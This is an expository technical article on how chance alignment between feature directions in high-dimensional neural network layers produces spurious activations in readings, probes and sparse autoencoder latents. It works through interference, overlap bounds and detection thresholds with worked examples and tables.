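# Spurious activations from random feature alignment in linear layers of neural networks

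## How a linear layer responds to a feature

A spurious activation in a neural network is a measurement that falsely indicates that the input has some property. Researchers often detect a property by measuring how far the network's internal state points in a particular direction. In a language model, that state has thousands of dimensions, so two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular but almost never exactly so. Each property that is present therefore slightly shifts the measurements for many others, and these shifts can add up to what looks like a detection. People who use these measurements to explain a network's answers or monitor it for unwanted behaviour need to know how large a measurement chance alone can produce.

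### Dot products, directions and readings

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the input as a list of d numbers called the activation vector, h. A language model has one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). The vector can also be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space.

A linear layer computes each output by multiplying every entry of h by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant, the bias. The sum of the products is the dot product of h with the weights. If h is (2, 1), the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the bias is −0.5, the output is 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.5. A layer with a thousand outputs computes a thousand such dot products, each with its own weights and bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard design of a language model in full.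 In that design, a nonlinear function then acts on each of the layer's outputs separately. The classic choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting units are the layer's neurons.

A direction here means a vector of length 1. The dot product of h with a direction equals the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. For a given length of h, it is largest when the two point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle is greater than 90 degrees. The weights (0.6, 0.8) have length 1. Longer weights pointing the same way would only multiply the result by a constant.

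A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog", that the network represents as a direction. Its strength varies from input to input. A feature's reading is the dot product of h with the feature's direction, used as an estimate of that strength.

### The assumption behind the reading

That estimate is only as good as an assumption about how the network lays out its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the assumption the form that most later work uses. If a layer represents n features with directions w₁ to wₙ, and their strengths on some input are f₁ to fₙ, then

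h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. This sum has to be linear in the strengths, but the strengths can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input. For example, no simple formula determines whether a string of letters is in French.

Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. A good deal of evidence supports its weak form, that some features have directions. Simple classifiers find directions for many properties, and adding such a direction to a network's activations often changes its output in the expected way. The strong form, that all features have directions, is false. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order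 around a circle, and do the same for the months. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it.

A linear fit can predict a feature's value well even when the activation vectors lie along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text. A linear fit to the activation vectors predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But the average activation vectors for each count lay along a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

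Results also depend on the choice of feature. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a test on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but reached 99% at telling whether a stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim "features are linear" can be tested only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. That seems right, and the same applies to any statement about the size of a reading.

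Engels and colleagues accommodate these exceptions by allowing each term in the sum to occupy a few dimensions instead of one, as a circle occupies a plane. They still require different terms to be nearly perpendicular. Small overlaps between unrelated features therefore remain, and they are simplest to study when each feature is a single direction.

### Superposition and interference

Put the sum for h into the dot product with wᵢ. Because wᵢ has length 1, its dot product with itself is 1, and the reading of feature i becomes

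wᵢ · h = fᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of fⱼ times wᵢ · wⱼ).

The first term is the strength the reading is supposed to estimate. The rest is interference from other features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add a third term for whatever h contains that the listed features do not account for. Nobody has the full list of features in a real network, so this term cannot be assumed to be zero.

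If all the directions were perpendicular, there would be no interference. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Any further direction is a mixture of those d, so it must overlap with at least one of them. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must therefore use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Shi and colleagues give the least overlap that n directions in d dimensions can have. The squared dot products of each direction with every other direction add up to at least n(n − d)/d.

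Overlap causes little interference when features are rare. Most features are absent from most inputs (few sentences mention a dog), and an absent feature has strength zero, so it doesn't interfere with others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and found that the networks represented extra features, in overlapping directions, when each feature was seldom present. It is less certain that large language models do the same, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis.

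A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when their directions are perpendicular, so such neurons, often the first evidence people cite for superposition, don't establish it. Suppose there are two features and two neurons, and each feature's direction lies along a different neuron's axis. Each neuron then responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, with a weight of about 0.71 in absolute value. The two directions are still perpendicular, so their dot product is zero and a reading along either one is exact. Superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, so rotating all the directions together cannot create or remove it.

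Several researchers now doubt that neurons mix unrelated concepts as much as the field had supposed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the best-known mixed neurons, those of the image network InceptionV1, were the result of flaws in the network's design and weak tools rather than superposition. If that holds up for language models, networks may rely on superposition less than many have assumed. Spurious activations would still occur, because a direction that a researcher draws at random, or fits to a small set of examples, will overlap with the directions the network uses even if those don't overlap with one another.

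### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful case fits on paper. Let three features A, B and C share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, 0.87), C = (−½, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½. Over the six ordered pairs, the squared dot products add up to 6 × ¼ = 1.5, which is the minimum n(n − d)/d for n = 3 directions in d = 2 dimensions. Suppose that strengths are never negative and that a feature has strength 1 when present.

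| Features present | Activation vector | Readings of A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the readings of B and C are negative when they should be zero. The ReLU sets them to zero, so the result is exact. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one occurs at a time. When A and B occur together, each lowers the other's reading by half. When all three occur, their arrows cancel, and the activation vector is the same as for an input with no features. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading the vector can tell those two inputs apart.

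These errors make features look weaker than they are, or make them vanish. The opposite error, a spurious activation, occurs if C is reversed to point along (½, 0.87). C is then at 60 degrees to both A and B, and its dot product with each is +½. When only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −½ and ½, and the ReLU leaves 1, 0 and ½. C appears to be present at half strength, although it is absent.

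The usual remedy is a negative bias. Subtracting ½ from every reading before the ReLU reduces the false ½ for C to zero, and doubling the outputs restores A to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw their small networks learn this arrangement, with slightly negative biases and longer weight vectors to compensate. However, the bias also eliminates the response to any feature present at strength ½ or less, and it works only against interference that is smaller than the signal. If A and B are both present, the activation vector is (½, 0.87), which is C's own direction. Their overlaps with C add up to a reading of 1, the same as C alone would give, while the readings of A and B are ½ each. With the bias in place, the layer outputs 1 for C and 0 for A and B, although only A and B are present.

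In the 120-degree arrangement every overlap is negative, which is why a ReLU suppresses the interference so well. Training can find such arrangements in small networks. Overlaps between unrelated directions are as likely to be positive as negative, and a ReLU does not suppress the positive ones.

Some interference comes from correlations in the data rather than from the chance alignment of random directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in Wikipedia text. Words that often appeared together ended up with overlapping directions, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". This helps on most inputs, because the second word is probably present. When it is absent, the result is still a spurious activation, but one that a calculation treating directions as random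 does not explain.

### Three tools that rely on directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to express activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction and a strength that depends on the input. The SAE computes this strength with a dot product, a bias and a ReLU or similar function, so a latent is a detector like the one just described and is subject to the same errors.

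A probe is a simple classifier, usually one direction and a threshold, that a researcher fits to activation vectors to detect a specified property. Fitting it requires labeled examples, such as sentences marked true or false. Lee and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information can be read from that layer, not that the network uses it.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a network's activations to change its output. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of one SAE latent in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the topic of the Golden Gate Bridge. Adding a vector v changes the reading of every feature by the dot product of v with that feature's direction, so steering affects every feature whose direction overlaps with v.

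### Two kinds of chance

Chance can mislead users of these tools in two ways. Two directions can overlap by chance, though the typical overlap shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. A neuron's activity can also match a set of labels by chance, which is more likely when there are few examples. Suppose someone labels ten sentences by tossing a coin, then looks for a neuron whose activity, above or below a fixed threshold, matches the labels. Each neuron has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a layer of 4,096 neurons will have, on average, about four perfect matches by chance alone.

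An overlap between two directions is easy to confuse with a correlation between a neuron's activations and a set of labels, because the mathematics is nearly the same. An overlap is the cosine of the angle between two lists of d numbers. A correlation is also a cosine, but between two lists with one entry per example, after subtracting each list's average. Using a hundred sentences instead of ten makes perfect chance matches with the labels very rare, but it doesn't change the angles between the network's directions. A wider layer makes typical overlaps smaller, but it also makes chance matches with the labels easier to find, because there are more neurons to search and a probe has more weights to adjust.

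## How closely unrelated directions line up by chance

The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which equals their cosine similarity because directions have length 1. The size of chance overlaps can be calculated exactly for isotropic random directions, which are drawn independently with every orientation equally likely. Real activation vectors are less evenly spread, so these results serve only as a baseline for comparison with real networks.

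### Two random directions

Let u and v be two isotropic random directions in d dimensions. Every orientation of v is equally likely, so the spread of possible overlaps is the same whichever way u points. Rotate the space until u lies along the first axis, so that u = (1, 0, …, 0). The dot product then picks out the first coordinate of v:

u · v = v₁.

The problem is now to find how large one coordinate of a random direction tends to be. Since v and −v are equally likely, positive and negative values of v₁ balance, and its mean is 0. The spread follows from the fact that v has length 1:

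v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d² = 1.

No axis is special, so all d terms have the same average. Those averages add up to 1, so each is 1/d. The cosine has mean 0, so its variance equals its average square, 1/d, and its standard deviation is 1/√d. This result is exact in any number of dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same argument to set a chance baseline for text embeddings with 384 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.051.

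The expected cosine of two random directions in d dimensions is zero. The root-mean-square cosine, which measures the typical distance from zero, is 1/√d, and some accounts mistakenly call this the "expected" cosine. The average absolute value is a little smaller, about 0.8/√d.

The spread is also nearly Gaussian (bell-shaped). To draw an isotropic random direction, a computer draws d independent numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then divides them all by the length of the resulting vector. That length is the square root of a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so for large d it is almost always close to √d. The first coordinate is therefore very nearly a Gaussian number divided by √d. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact probability density of a cosine c, which is proportional to

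(1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2).

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, and every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. As d grows, the density falls more steeply on both sides of zero and approaches the Gaussian curve e^(−dc²/2), which has variance 1/d. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors in a random lattice* (2010) traces this result to the mathematician Émile Borel.

| Dimensions d | A model of that width | Standard deviation of the cosine | Same, as an angle from perpendicular | Pairs with a cosine beyond 0.1 in size |
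|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 small | 0.036 | 2.1° | about 0.6% |
| 4,096 | LLaMA 7B | 0.016 | 0.9° | about 1 in 7 billion |
| 12,288 | GPT-3 | 0.009 | 0.5° | about 1 in 10²⁸ |

The typical overlap halves when the number of dimensions quadruples, but the chance of a large overlap falls much faster. A cosine of 0.1 is 2.8 standard deviations from zero at d = 768 and 6.4 at d = 4,096. The same cosine can be unremarkable in a small model but strong evidence of a real relationship in a larger one, as long as only one pair was compared.

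### The closest of many

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as its threshold for a significant cosine, because over 99.7% of random pairs fall within it. That is reasonable for a single pair, but usually there are many pairs. Someone who compares one direction with 100,000 unrelated ones should expect about 270 to cross the threshold by chance.

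To find how close the closest will be, count how many directions should exceed a given cosine t. The chance that one random direction does so is roughly e^(−dt²/2), ignoring a factor that matters less. Among n directions, the expected number is therefore about n × e^(−dt²/2). The largest cosine should lie near the value of t at which this number drops to 1, which is

t ≈ √(2 ln n / d),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 100,000 and d = 4,096 this gives 0.075, almost five times the typical overlap of 0.016.

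The closest pair is closer still, because 100,000 directions form about five billion pairs. Cai and colleagues proved that when n is not too large relative to d, the largest squared cosine among all pairs is about (4 ln n − ln ln n)/d, give or take a random amount whose distribution they also derive. The formula gives a cosine of about 0.10 here. This roughly agrees with the table, where one pair in seven billion has a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value, so five billion pairs should contain about one.

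Both figures grow very slowly with the number of directions. Increasing that number from 100,000 to ten million raises the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour only from 0.075 to 0.089.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give a closed form that avoids the approximation. Their benchmark tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, and they wanted to know how much those directions overlap. Let F(x²) be the probability that the squared cosine of two random directions is at most x². (The squared cosine follows a standard distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d − 1)/2.) For a direction to have no neighbour with a cosine beyond x in size, each of the other n − 1 directions must stay within that limit. They do so independently, so the probabilities multiply:

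P(largest overlap ≤ x) = F(x²)^(n − 1).

For the benchmark, the average direction's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closed form gives about 0.071, slightly below the simple formula's 0.075. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also offer a shortcut, √(ln n / d), but it lacks the factor of 2 and gives only 0.11 for their own benchmark. The corrected version, √(2 ln n / d), gives 0.16. It also matches their calculation that even ten trillion directions have closest neighbours with cosines below 0.1 once d reaches 6,000.

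### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

The same counting shows that, for any n up to e^(dt²/4), there is a set of n directions in which no overlap exceeds t in size. The chance that a random pair exceeds t is below 2e^(−dt²/2), and n directions form fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed t is below n² × e^(−dt²/2). For n in this range, that bound is at most 1. The expected number is therefore less than 1, so at least some random draws must contain no such pair.

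The number of directions therefore grows exponentially with d, and doubling d squares it. With a limit of 0.1, at least about 28,000 directions fit at d = 4,096 and 22 trillion at d = 12,288. At d = 768 the lower bound is only six, which is useless because 768 exactly perpendicular directions exist.

Researchers usually credit this fact to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about distances. For any n points in a space of any dimension, the lemma guarantees a map into a space of about 8 ln n / ε² dimensions that changes the squared distance between any two points by at most a fraction ε. (The constant 8 varies between proofs.) Suppose the points are the origin and the tips of n perpendicular vectors of length 1. After the mapping, each vector still has a squared length near 1, and the squared distance between any two tips is still near 2. The dot product of two vectors a and b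 is half of |a|² + |b|² − |a − b|², so it is now within 2ε of zero, and the vectors are nearly perpendicular in a much smaller space.

Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for almost any useful ε, some sets of points need as many dimensions as the lemma requires, up to a constant factor. But their result is about preserving distances in arbitrary sets of points, and a set of nearly perpendicular directions can fit in far fewer dimensions. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions*, calculated what the lemma guarantees at the widths of real language models. In 768 dimensions, it guarantees only 13 directions with overlaps up to ⅓. With overlaps up to 0.1, it guarantees no more directions than a set of perpendicular axes provides until d reaches about 30,000. Yet Luisto used a computer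 search to find 5,000 directions in 768 dimensions with no overlap above 0.067.

Upper limits are no more informative. Luisto calculated how many directions could fit in 768 dimensions if each took up its own patch of the sphere's surface, and got a maximum of about 10¹³⁴ for overlaps up to 0.1. The same method gives about 10¹¹⁷ for exactly perpendicular directions, although the true maximum is 768. Nobody knows the true maximum for small overlaps.

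The lemma proves that a good arrangement of directions exists, but not that training finds one. It also limits only the overlap between pairs of directions, which Shi and colleagues point out is not enough alone to guarantee that a network can recover features from a sum of many such directions.

### A floor under the worst overlap

The Welch bound sets a minimum on the largest overlap in any arrangement of directions. It follows from the fact, given earlier, that the squared overlaps of n directions in d dimensions add up to at least n(n − d)/d. The proof of that fact uses an n × n table of all the dot products, including those of each direction with itself. The n entries on the diagonal are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues (the numbers that describe how strongly it stretches space along its main axes) add up to n. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d of the eigenvalues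 are not zero. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the d eigenvalues all equal n/d, giving n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum of n(n − d)/d for the squared overlaps.

This total covers n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average. Therefore

largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

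When the number of directions n is much larger than the dimension d, the lower bound on the largest overlap between any two of them is approximately 1/√d, as the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is 0.015, about the same as the typical overlap between random directions.

Few arrangements of directions reach the lower bound on the largest overlap. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) explains that every pair must overlap by the same amount and the directions must be spread evenly over the space. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane meet both conditions. *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016) shows that, with real numbers, no arrangement of more than d(d + 1)/2 directions in d dimensions can reach the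 bound. For d = 768, that limit is 295,296 directions.

The bound also barely changes with the number of directions once there are many. It stays at about 1/√d for a million directions or a trillion, although the smallest achievable maximum overlap keeps rising as the number of directions grows. The bound applies to the largest overlap in the whole set, so an individual direction can still be perpendicular to all the others.

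### Whether careful placement beats chance

Careful placement can reduce average overlap only slightly below that of random directions. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, which for 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions is 4% above the minimum. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) made the comparison using the best linear readout for each set, which tilts each reading direction to pick up less from the other features. Random sets came within 0.05% of the minimum, with between 4.5 and 85 times as many features as dimensions.

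Random sets also come close to this floor, which rules out some researchers' inference that closeness to it shows training finds efficient arrangements. Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 matrices from trained systems, 24 of them SAE dictionaries, and each was 0.6% to 20% further from the floor than a random set of the same shape. When they trained SAEs on a copy of a language model with random weights, this extra overlap nearly vanished. It therefore comes from what the model had learned, not from the way SAEs are fitted.

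The worst overlap is harder to settle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from sphere-packing bounds that, at practical sizes, the best possible placement gives essentially the same closest neighbours as random placement. Luisto's searches suggest that this is too strong:

| Directions in 768 dimensions | Closest pair, random placement | Closest pair, best found by Luisto | Welch floor |
|---|---|---|---|
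| 1,000 | about 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 8,000 | about 0.21 | 0.082 | 0.034 |

The values for random directions come from Cai and colleagues' formula. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure the average cosine between each direction and its closest neighbour. That average is about 0.15 for 8,000 random directions, whereas no two directions in Luisto's set have a cosine above 0.082.

The disagreement probably comes from minimising different quantities. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to spread out their benchmark's directions by reducing the sum of squared overlaps, which random directions almost minimise already. Luisto used a penalty that rises steeply for the closest pairs. The advantage of careful placement does shrink as directions are added, from a factor of nearly six to about two and a half in the table. With millions of directions, random placement may well be close to the best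 available.

### Typical and worst-case overlap

Confusing the typical overlap with the worst one leads to large errors. An informal online estimate of the drawbacks of superposition used √(8 ln n / d), a figure from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as the typical interference that one active feature adds to the reading of another. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.15, nearly ten times the true typical value. This gave a limit of d/(8 ln n) features active at once in a layer, or 44 in this example.

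Commenters objected that the typical overlap of random directions is 1/√d, which raises the limit on simultaneously active features to d, or 4,096. At both the original limit and this one, the combined interference is as large as the signal, so the usable number is lower. Another reader applied the formula to 100 features in 100 dimensions and found that it allowed fewer than three to be active at once, although 100 perpendicular directions would let all of them be active without interference. The author accepted that the lemma bounds the worst error in a good arrangement, and that the estimate had assumed without proof that the typical error would be of similar size. The lemma's figure is also an error in squared distances rather than an overlap, and converting it to a bound on the cosine at least doubles it.

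For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the figures compare as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Welch floor under the worst overlap | √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) | 0.015 |
| Typical overlap of a random pair | 1/√d | 0.016 |
| Closest neighbour of one random direction | √(2 ln n / d) | 0.075 |
| Closest of all random pairs | √((4 ln n − ln ln n)/d) | 0.10 |
| Distance error in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma | √(8 ln n / d) | 0.15 |

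The typical overlap applies when many features interfere at once, because large and small overlaps of both signs then mix. The closest-pair overlap is needed for a guarantee, for example that no single feature, at a given strength, can push any other feature's reading past a threshold. The closest-neighbour overlap is the right standard for judging a match found by searching. If a researcher searches a dictionary of 100,000 latents for the one most similar to a new direction, and the best match has a cosine of 0.07, that match is no closer than chance would produce.

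## How chance overlaps add up in a reading

At d = 4,096, a single feature of strength 1 typically shifts another feature's reading by only 0.016. But most inputs have many features, and each adds its own shift, so the total depends on how much these shifts cancel.

### The noise level of an absent feature

A reading combines the signal, which is the feature's own strength, with interference and the effect of a residual, the part of h that the listed features do not account for. Let feature i, with direction wᵢ, be absent, let k other features be present at strength 1, and leave out the residual for now. The reading is then a sum of k overlaps, x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k. Squaring this sum gives k squares, such as x₁², and k(k − 1) cross terms, such as x₁x₂. Each square averages 1/d. If the directions are isotropic and independent, the average of x₁x₂ equals the average of x₁ times the average of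 x₂, and both of those are zero. The cross terms therefore average zero, the variance of the reading is k/d, and the noise level is

√(k/d).

Interference grows only as the square root of the number of features present, because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. This depends heavily on the overlaps averaging zero. Suppose they averaged 0.01 instead, which is less than the typical size of a single overlap at d = 4,096. A hundred features would then add 1 to the reading on average, as much as the feature being read would add if it were present.

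The same result follows more directly from the length of h. If wᵢ is an isotropic random direction independent of h, the reading is |h| times a random cosine, so its standard deviation is |h|/√d regardless of how h was formed. When h is the sum of k random directions, its length is close to √k, which again gives √(k/d). This argument also covers features of unequal strength and the residual. A feature of strength 3 contributes as much variance as nine features of strength 1, and a residual contributes variance in proportion to its squared length. If the features present point in similar directions, h is longer than √k and the noise level is higher.

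### A hundred real features and 69 false ones

A layer with d = 4,096 might represent 100,000 features in random directions. Suppose an input contains 100 of them, each at strength 1, and a feature counts as detected if its reading exceeds 0.5. The noise level is √(100/4,096) = 0.156, so the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. An absent feature has a 0.069% chance of crossing it. Since 99,900 features are absent, about 69 of them cross the threshold, in addition to the 100 that are present.

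If all features are equally common, four in ten detections are wrong, even though each detector looks excellent when tested alone. A detector raises a false alarm on only about one in 1,450 of the inputs that lack its feature, but the feature is present in only one input in a thousand, so true detections are also rare.

| Features present (k) | Noise level | Distance to a threshold of 0.5 | False detections per input |
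|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.110 | 4.5 standard deviations | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 3.2 | 69 |
| 200 | 0.221 | 2.3 | about 1,200 |
| 400 | 0.313 | 1.6 | about 5,500 |

Reducing the number of features present from 100 to 50 cuts false detections by a factor of more than 200. The Gaussian tail falls so steeply that a modest change in a layer's input can take it from almost no errors to dozens. For the same reason, an unexplained residual in h can add many false detections. If h contains 100 known features plus a residual of equal length, the noise level is the same as for 200 features, and about 1,200 absent features cross the threshold.

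For n features and a threshold t, the expected number of false detections is roughly n × e^(−dt²/2k), which stays below 1 when k is less than dt²/(2 ln n). With a threshold of ½, that limit is d/(8 ln n), or 44 features here. Using the exact Gaussian tail raises it to 56. The informal online estimate discussed earlier reached the same formula by a faulty argument, but the formula is about right as a limit on when false detections begin.

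### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold removes false detections but misses more of the features that are present. With 100 features present, the trade is as follows.

| Threshold | Absent features detected | Present features missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 520 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 10 |

A threshold of ½ seems natural because it is halfway between absent and present. It would be the best choice if absent and present features were equally numerous, but here there are 999 absent features for every present one. The fewest errors in total occur where the two groups contribute equally many readings, which is at

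t = ½ + (k/d) ln((n − k)/k).

In this example t is 0.67, and each input produces about one false detection and between one and two misses.

A neuron can apply this threshold with a bias of −0.67 followed by a ReLU, which reduces the output for a feature of strength 1 to 0.33. Tripling the weights and bias restores the output to 1 but also triples its noise, to nearly 0.5. The thresholded output is a more reliable sign that the feature is present, but a less accurate measure of its strength. For a feature of strength 0.6, the neuron outputs zero about two times in three.

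A fixed bias suits only one noise level. If an input has 200 features instead of 100, about 120 absent features cross the threshold of 0.67. To prevent this, the network would need a bias that rises with the length of h, or a way to keep that length steady.

### Accuracy on every input

The √(k/d) rule applies when the features present in an input are unrelated to the absent one, but other inputs can produce much larger false readings. For any one direction, the 100 features that overlap with it most, out of 100,000, have an average cosine of about 0.053. If those 100 features were present, the absent feature would have a reading of about 5.3, more than five times that of a feature that is actually present. Eight or nine well-chosen features could push the reading past 0.5. Such combinations almost never arise when features occur independently, but real features do not, and a guarantee for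 every input has to cover these combinations.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how wide a layer must be to provide that guarantee. Let n be the number of features, d the width of the layer, and k the largest number of features present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The smallest d that lets one fixed linear map recover every strength to within an error ε, on every such input, is k² up to logarithmic factors.

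If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k features contribute at most ε in total. By the counting argument in the previous section, n directions with overlaps of at most t exist once the width d reaches about 4 ln n / t². Setting t = ε/k gives a sufficient width of about 4k² ln n / ε². The width grows as k² because the permitted overlap shrinks as 1/k, while chance overlaps shrink only as 1/√d.

The other half gives a minimum width for any linear scheme. It uses an n × n table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature, with diagonal entries that must be close to 1. The table's rank (its number of independent rows) is at most d, but a theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about n/4k features therefore contains a pair in which one disturbs the reading of the other by more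 than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then shows that there are enough such pairs for at least 2k features to disturb the same readout. At least k of these disturb it in the same direction, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are present together. The required width is therefore at least about k² ln(n/k) / ln k, times a constant that depends on ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change this conclusion. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a linear map followed by a bias and any increasing function, in the case where each feature is either present or absent. Such a function preserves the order of the readings, so if its outputs separate present from absent, a threshold on the original readings would too. The encoder of a standard SAE is a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, so the bound applies to it.

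A ReLU still helps small networks when performance is averaged over inputs. Shi and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. One ReLU reads the positive side and another reads the negative side. They are correct unless both features are present, and the share of variance they explain approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout stays at 50%. When both features are present, h is zero and both ReLUs are wrong. This failure has little effect on the average when the features are rare, but it rules out a guarantee for every input.

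Garg and colleagues also separate the direction that represents a feature from the direction used to read it. Only the overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's representation causes interference. They construct an example in which every feature is readable even though all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction, and so do all the readout vectors. This requires longer vectors. If all vectors have a length close to 1 and the error must be small, each readout has to point nearly the same way as its feature, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

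Choosing a readout separately from the features' own directions can greatly reduce the average error without improving detection. Shi and colleagues consider features that vary independently by the same amount, with directions spread evenly over the space. The best linear readout then has an average squared error n/d times smaller than readings along the features' own directions, which is a factor of 24 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. Here, though, the best readout is just the ordinary reading multiplied by d/n, or 0.04. This shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so it makes exactly the same false detections when the threshold is multiplied by the same factor.

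### Why sparse optimisation needs less width

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements, gives a much more favourable result. If at most k of n features are present, a width of about k log(n/k), times a constant, is enough to recover all their strengths exactly. (Shi and colleagues write d for the number of features, so their version is k log(d/k).) The usual method, basis pursuit, chooses the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h.

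The two results are consistent because they concern different ways of reading the same vector. A linear readout uses fixed weights for each feature, so it does not distinguish a reading caused by that feature from one caused by several others that overlap with it. Basis pursuit solves for all the features together, so it can identify A and B as present and attribute the raised reading of C to them. This still requires a suitable set of directions, which a random set very probably is. Basis pursuit would wrongly choose C in the earlier example with three directions in a plane, where A and B together produced the same vector as C alone.

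| Requirement | Width needed | For n = 100,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of ½, about one false detection or fewer on a typical input | about 8k ln n | about 9,200 |
| One linear map, error below ε on every input | between k² ln(n/k)/ln k and k² ln n, times constants | 15,000 to 115,000, times constants |
| Basis pursuit, exact strengths on every input | k ln(n/k), times a constant | 690, times a constant |

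On typical inputs, then, even a simple threshold needs a width that grows only in proportion to k. It needs a width that grows with k² to handle the rare combinations too. Basis pursuit handles them with less width, but it has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer cannot do.

### Weights that store many associations

Weights interfere with one another in the same way as features. Suppose that a layer should turn the input direction u₁ into the output direction v₁, u₂ into v₂, and so on for P pairs. The simplest weight matrix for the job is

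W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ + … + v_Pu_Pᵀ.

Each term takes the dot product of the input with uᵢ and multiplies vᵢ by the result. For an input x, the output is therefore

Wx = (u₁ · x)v₁ + (u₂ · x)v₂ + … + (u_P · x)v_P.

If the input directions are perpendicular, the input u₁ produces exactly v₁. When the layer stores more input-output pairs than it has input dimensions, the input directions must overlap, so any input produces small amounts of many stored outputs.

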